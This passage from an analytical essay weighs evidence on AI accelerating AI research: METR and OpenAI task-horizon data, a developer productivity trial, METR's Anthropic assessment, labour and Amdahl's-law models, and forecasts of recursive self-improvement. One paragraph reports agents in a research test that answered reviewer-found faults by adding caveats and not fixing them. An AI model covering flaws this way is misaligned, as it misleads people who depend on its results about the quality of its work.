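Part of the difference comes from whose time counts as the human baseline. METR's times come from people who are skilled but new to the problem, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that METR knew this and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a specialist 2.7, so the choice of baseline could explain nearly the whole gap. The kind of task surely matters too. On a checkable task, an agent can see its error and try again, but it gets no such signal when it sets up an experiment badly.

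A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that others depend on. For an 80% success rate, the same rough curve gives a horizon of about 16 minutes in October, up from 13 in March. Over the same seven months, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. The 80% figures are uncertain because they require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. But Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for impossible tasks and faulty tools, also gets 16 minutes, and nine for Google. He says the horizon for reliable work is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. If he is right, people will still need to check agents' work on short tasks even as agents take on much longer ones.

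### Developers who felt faster

Before companies began to publish these measurements, most evidence of speed-ups came from asking people. A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows how unreliable their answers can be. In the trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

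The programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

AI has improved a great deal since then, and METR's follow-up suggested that it now speeds programmers up. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. These estimates probably understate the speed-up, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A randomized trial works only if participants accept being assigned to work either with or without AI, and by 2026 many no longer would. Good trials have therefore become harder to run, while the speed-up has become large enough to matter.

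We therefore can't use the 2025 result to judge what today's agents can do. But people have probably not become better at judging their own speed as the models have improved, so the self-reports from AI companies still need checking against other evidence.

### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

The most ambitious attempt to check them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured the company's output with an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks.

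Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of today's acceleration comes from Anthropic's own use of AI, mainly as an assistant to its researchers. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

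Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since the other inputs include staff and experiments as well as training compute, but it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

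The index also covers only the skills that benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration in public models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to find the cause of an acceleration. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier as a whole since late 2024. The acceleration is much larger in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculates that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. But OpenAI attributes this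 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

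AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose better methods supplied a share a of the old rate of progress, and training runs keep growing as before. For the total to double, the methods must improve x times as fast, where

a·x + (1 − a) = 2, so x = (1 + a)/a

If a was a half, x is 3, and if a was two thirds, x is 2.5. Cotra gives this range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

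Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour, L, and computing for experiments, K. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × K)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that roughly 10 times as much labour is needed, though she calls this very uncertain.

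Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But self-reports in the 2025 trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and OpenAI's researchers implied a factor of only about 1.7 when asked what they would give up. The companies and the questions differ, so neither number refutes the other. People probably think harder about giving up colleagues than about naming a multiple. If 1.7 is closer to the truth at Anthropic too, either progress there hasn't doubled or something besides AI accounts for a large part of the increase.

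### What a whole field would need

The shares that Amdahl's law gives for Weil's 25 years in 5 (80% of the work) and for a tenfold gain (90%) assume that AI makes its part infinitely fast. With realistic speeds, the shares are higher:

| Speed-up of the whole field | AI infinitely fast | AI 100 times faster | AI 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| 5 times | 80% | 81% | 89% |
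| 10 times | 90% | 91% | 100% |

OpenAI's success rates are well short of that. If agents instantly finish 46% of a researcher's work, measured by time, and don't help with the rest, the researcher works about 1.9 times as fast. If explaining each task to the agent and checking the result takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, whether or not the agent succeeds, the figure falls to about 1.6. If it takes a fifth, the figure falls to 1.35. In that case, halving the time spent explaining and checking would help about as much as raising the success rate from 46% to 56%.

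Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, because it assumes that extra thought can partly replace experiments, but labour has to grow much faster than speed. With the same computing for experiments, a field would need 25 times the labour to go five times as fast, and 100 times the labour to go ten times as fast. Amdahl's law fits better where a step has a fixed length, such as a clinical trial. Cotra's formula fits better where a clever researcher can get more out of each experiment, and most sciences include some work of both kinds.

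OpenAI's September report says the company's overall progress probably won't keep pace with its task measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that as agents take over the easy tasks, tasks that are hard to automate make up more of the researchers' remaining work. Computing power could also run short as other bottlenecks ease.

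### Choosing questions

Choosing what to work on is one of the tasks agents have hardly begun to do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the ideas, though one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

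*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test in which a Princeton-based team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never changed course afterward. When their own AI reviewers pointed out faults, they added caveats instead of fixing the problems. Both attempts stopped with more than half of the money unspent, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped.

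Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults resemble those Hong found at Epoch AI, where the models also relied on first attempts.

Another METR experiment compares the cost of research by AI agents and by humans. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly tuned version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Agents were cheaper than humans only for small improvements, with a budget of $3,300 at most.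 Newer models would probably do better. The comparison is fairer than most because it counts failed ideas on both sides.

### Checking and absorbing results

A field also has to check and absorb what its researchers produce. OpenAI's October release showed that proofs can appear much faster than qualified people can read them, and the same is happening to papers in general. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

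Submissions kept growing despite the cap, reaching 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Few researchers ever wrote more than two papers a month, so the limit can restrain only the most prolific. If the number of papers doubles while the number of important results stays the same, readers have to look through twice as many papers to find each important result.

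AI can do part of the reading too. But models in Epoch AI's test preferred their own work to better human work, so they are not yet good judges of which papers deserve attention.

### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 comes with a list of things that would hold even a very intelligent AI back. *Machines of Loving Grace* names five:

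- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- constraints from people, including laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though never around physical law. His estimate of a tenfold speed-up is a guess about the net effect of these limits and the AI's abilities.

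Most of the forecasts from November 2026 concern AI research, which depends less on the outside world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic.

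The argument for such short timelines is that each acceleration speeds up the next. If AI lets researchers build the next model in six months, that model helps them build its successor in three, and each step keeps taking half as long as the one before, any number of steps would fit into one year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation like this leads to superintelligence within a year. But if each step needs more work than the last because ideas are getting harder to find, the steps may shrink only slowly or grow longer. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

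In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he changed his mind mostly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar argument in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes a model that had been attempting open problems and, after one upgrade, began to solve them one after another. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could follow as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in that field have often gone unnoticed for years. The comparison between mathematics and AI research is reasonable but incomplete, because a proof can be checked without an experiment, while a new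 training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier conversation with Patel, in April 2025, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu argued that progress depends on many inputs growing together, including computing, data and real-world experience. They compared AI progress to the industrial revolution, which needed much more than stronger engines.

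Zvi agrees that things are moving fast but thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Much of the disagreement arises because people extrapolate from different measurements. Suppose the target is an agent that succeeds half the time at projects that would take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Starting from METR's 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach this target in autumn 2028. Starting from the 2 hours 15 minutes calculated from OpenAI's data, which doubled about every five months between March and October, they would reach it in late 2030. If agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the date implied by the same data is much later still. All of these calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant.

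Even if the shortest timelines for AI research are right, other sciences may not speed up as much. Biology experiments could still have to wait for mice to grow, even if an AI matches the best biologist in every respect by 2030, as Patel expects.

### What would count against each forecast

The AI Futures Project has made the forecast that will be easiest to test. If AI companies still depend on people to choose research directions at the end of 2027, the project was wrong about what was likely. The forecast makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, which could make it harder to judge because OpenAI already paused some of its training twice in 2026. There may also be earlier signs. If Anthropic's use of AI keeps growing but its index falls back to the old rate, AI was probably not the main cause of the acceleration. If agents keep getting better at checkable tasks but METR's staff still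 find the agents' evaluation designs useless, that would also count against short timelines.

Patel's argument depends on AI research turning out like mathematics. It would be undermined if, over a year, models proved theorems easily but contributed few of the central ideas behind new models. OpenAI's question about where ideas came from is a good way to find out, if the company keeps asking it and publishes the answers.

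Erdil's view would be hard to defend if a company's progress became several times faster while its computing for experiments grew no faster than before, because that would mean thought can replace experiments far more than he believes. Naam's criticism depends on reliable work remaining far behind the benchmarks, so he would be wrong if OpenAI's 80% horizon began to double every few months. OpenAI's next few reports should show whether that happens.

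Amodei's forecast for biology can't be proved wrong yet, because its 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists. If drug programs still take about 13 years several years after such AI arrives, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Faster discovery of drug candidates alone would not be enough to confirm it, because according to the figures for drug programs, even instant discovery would save only a third of the time.
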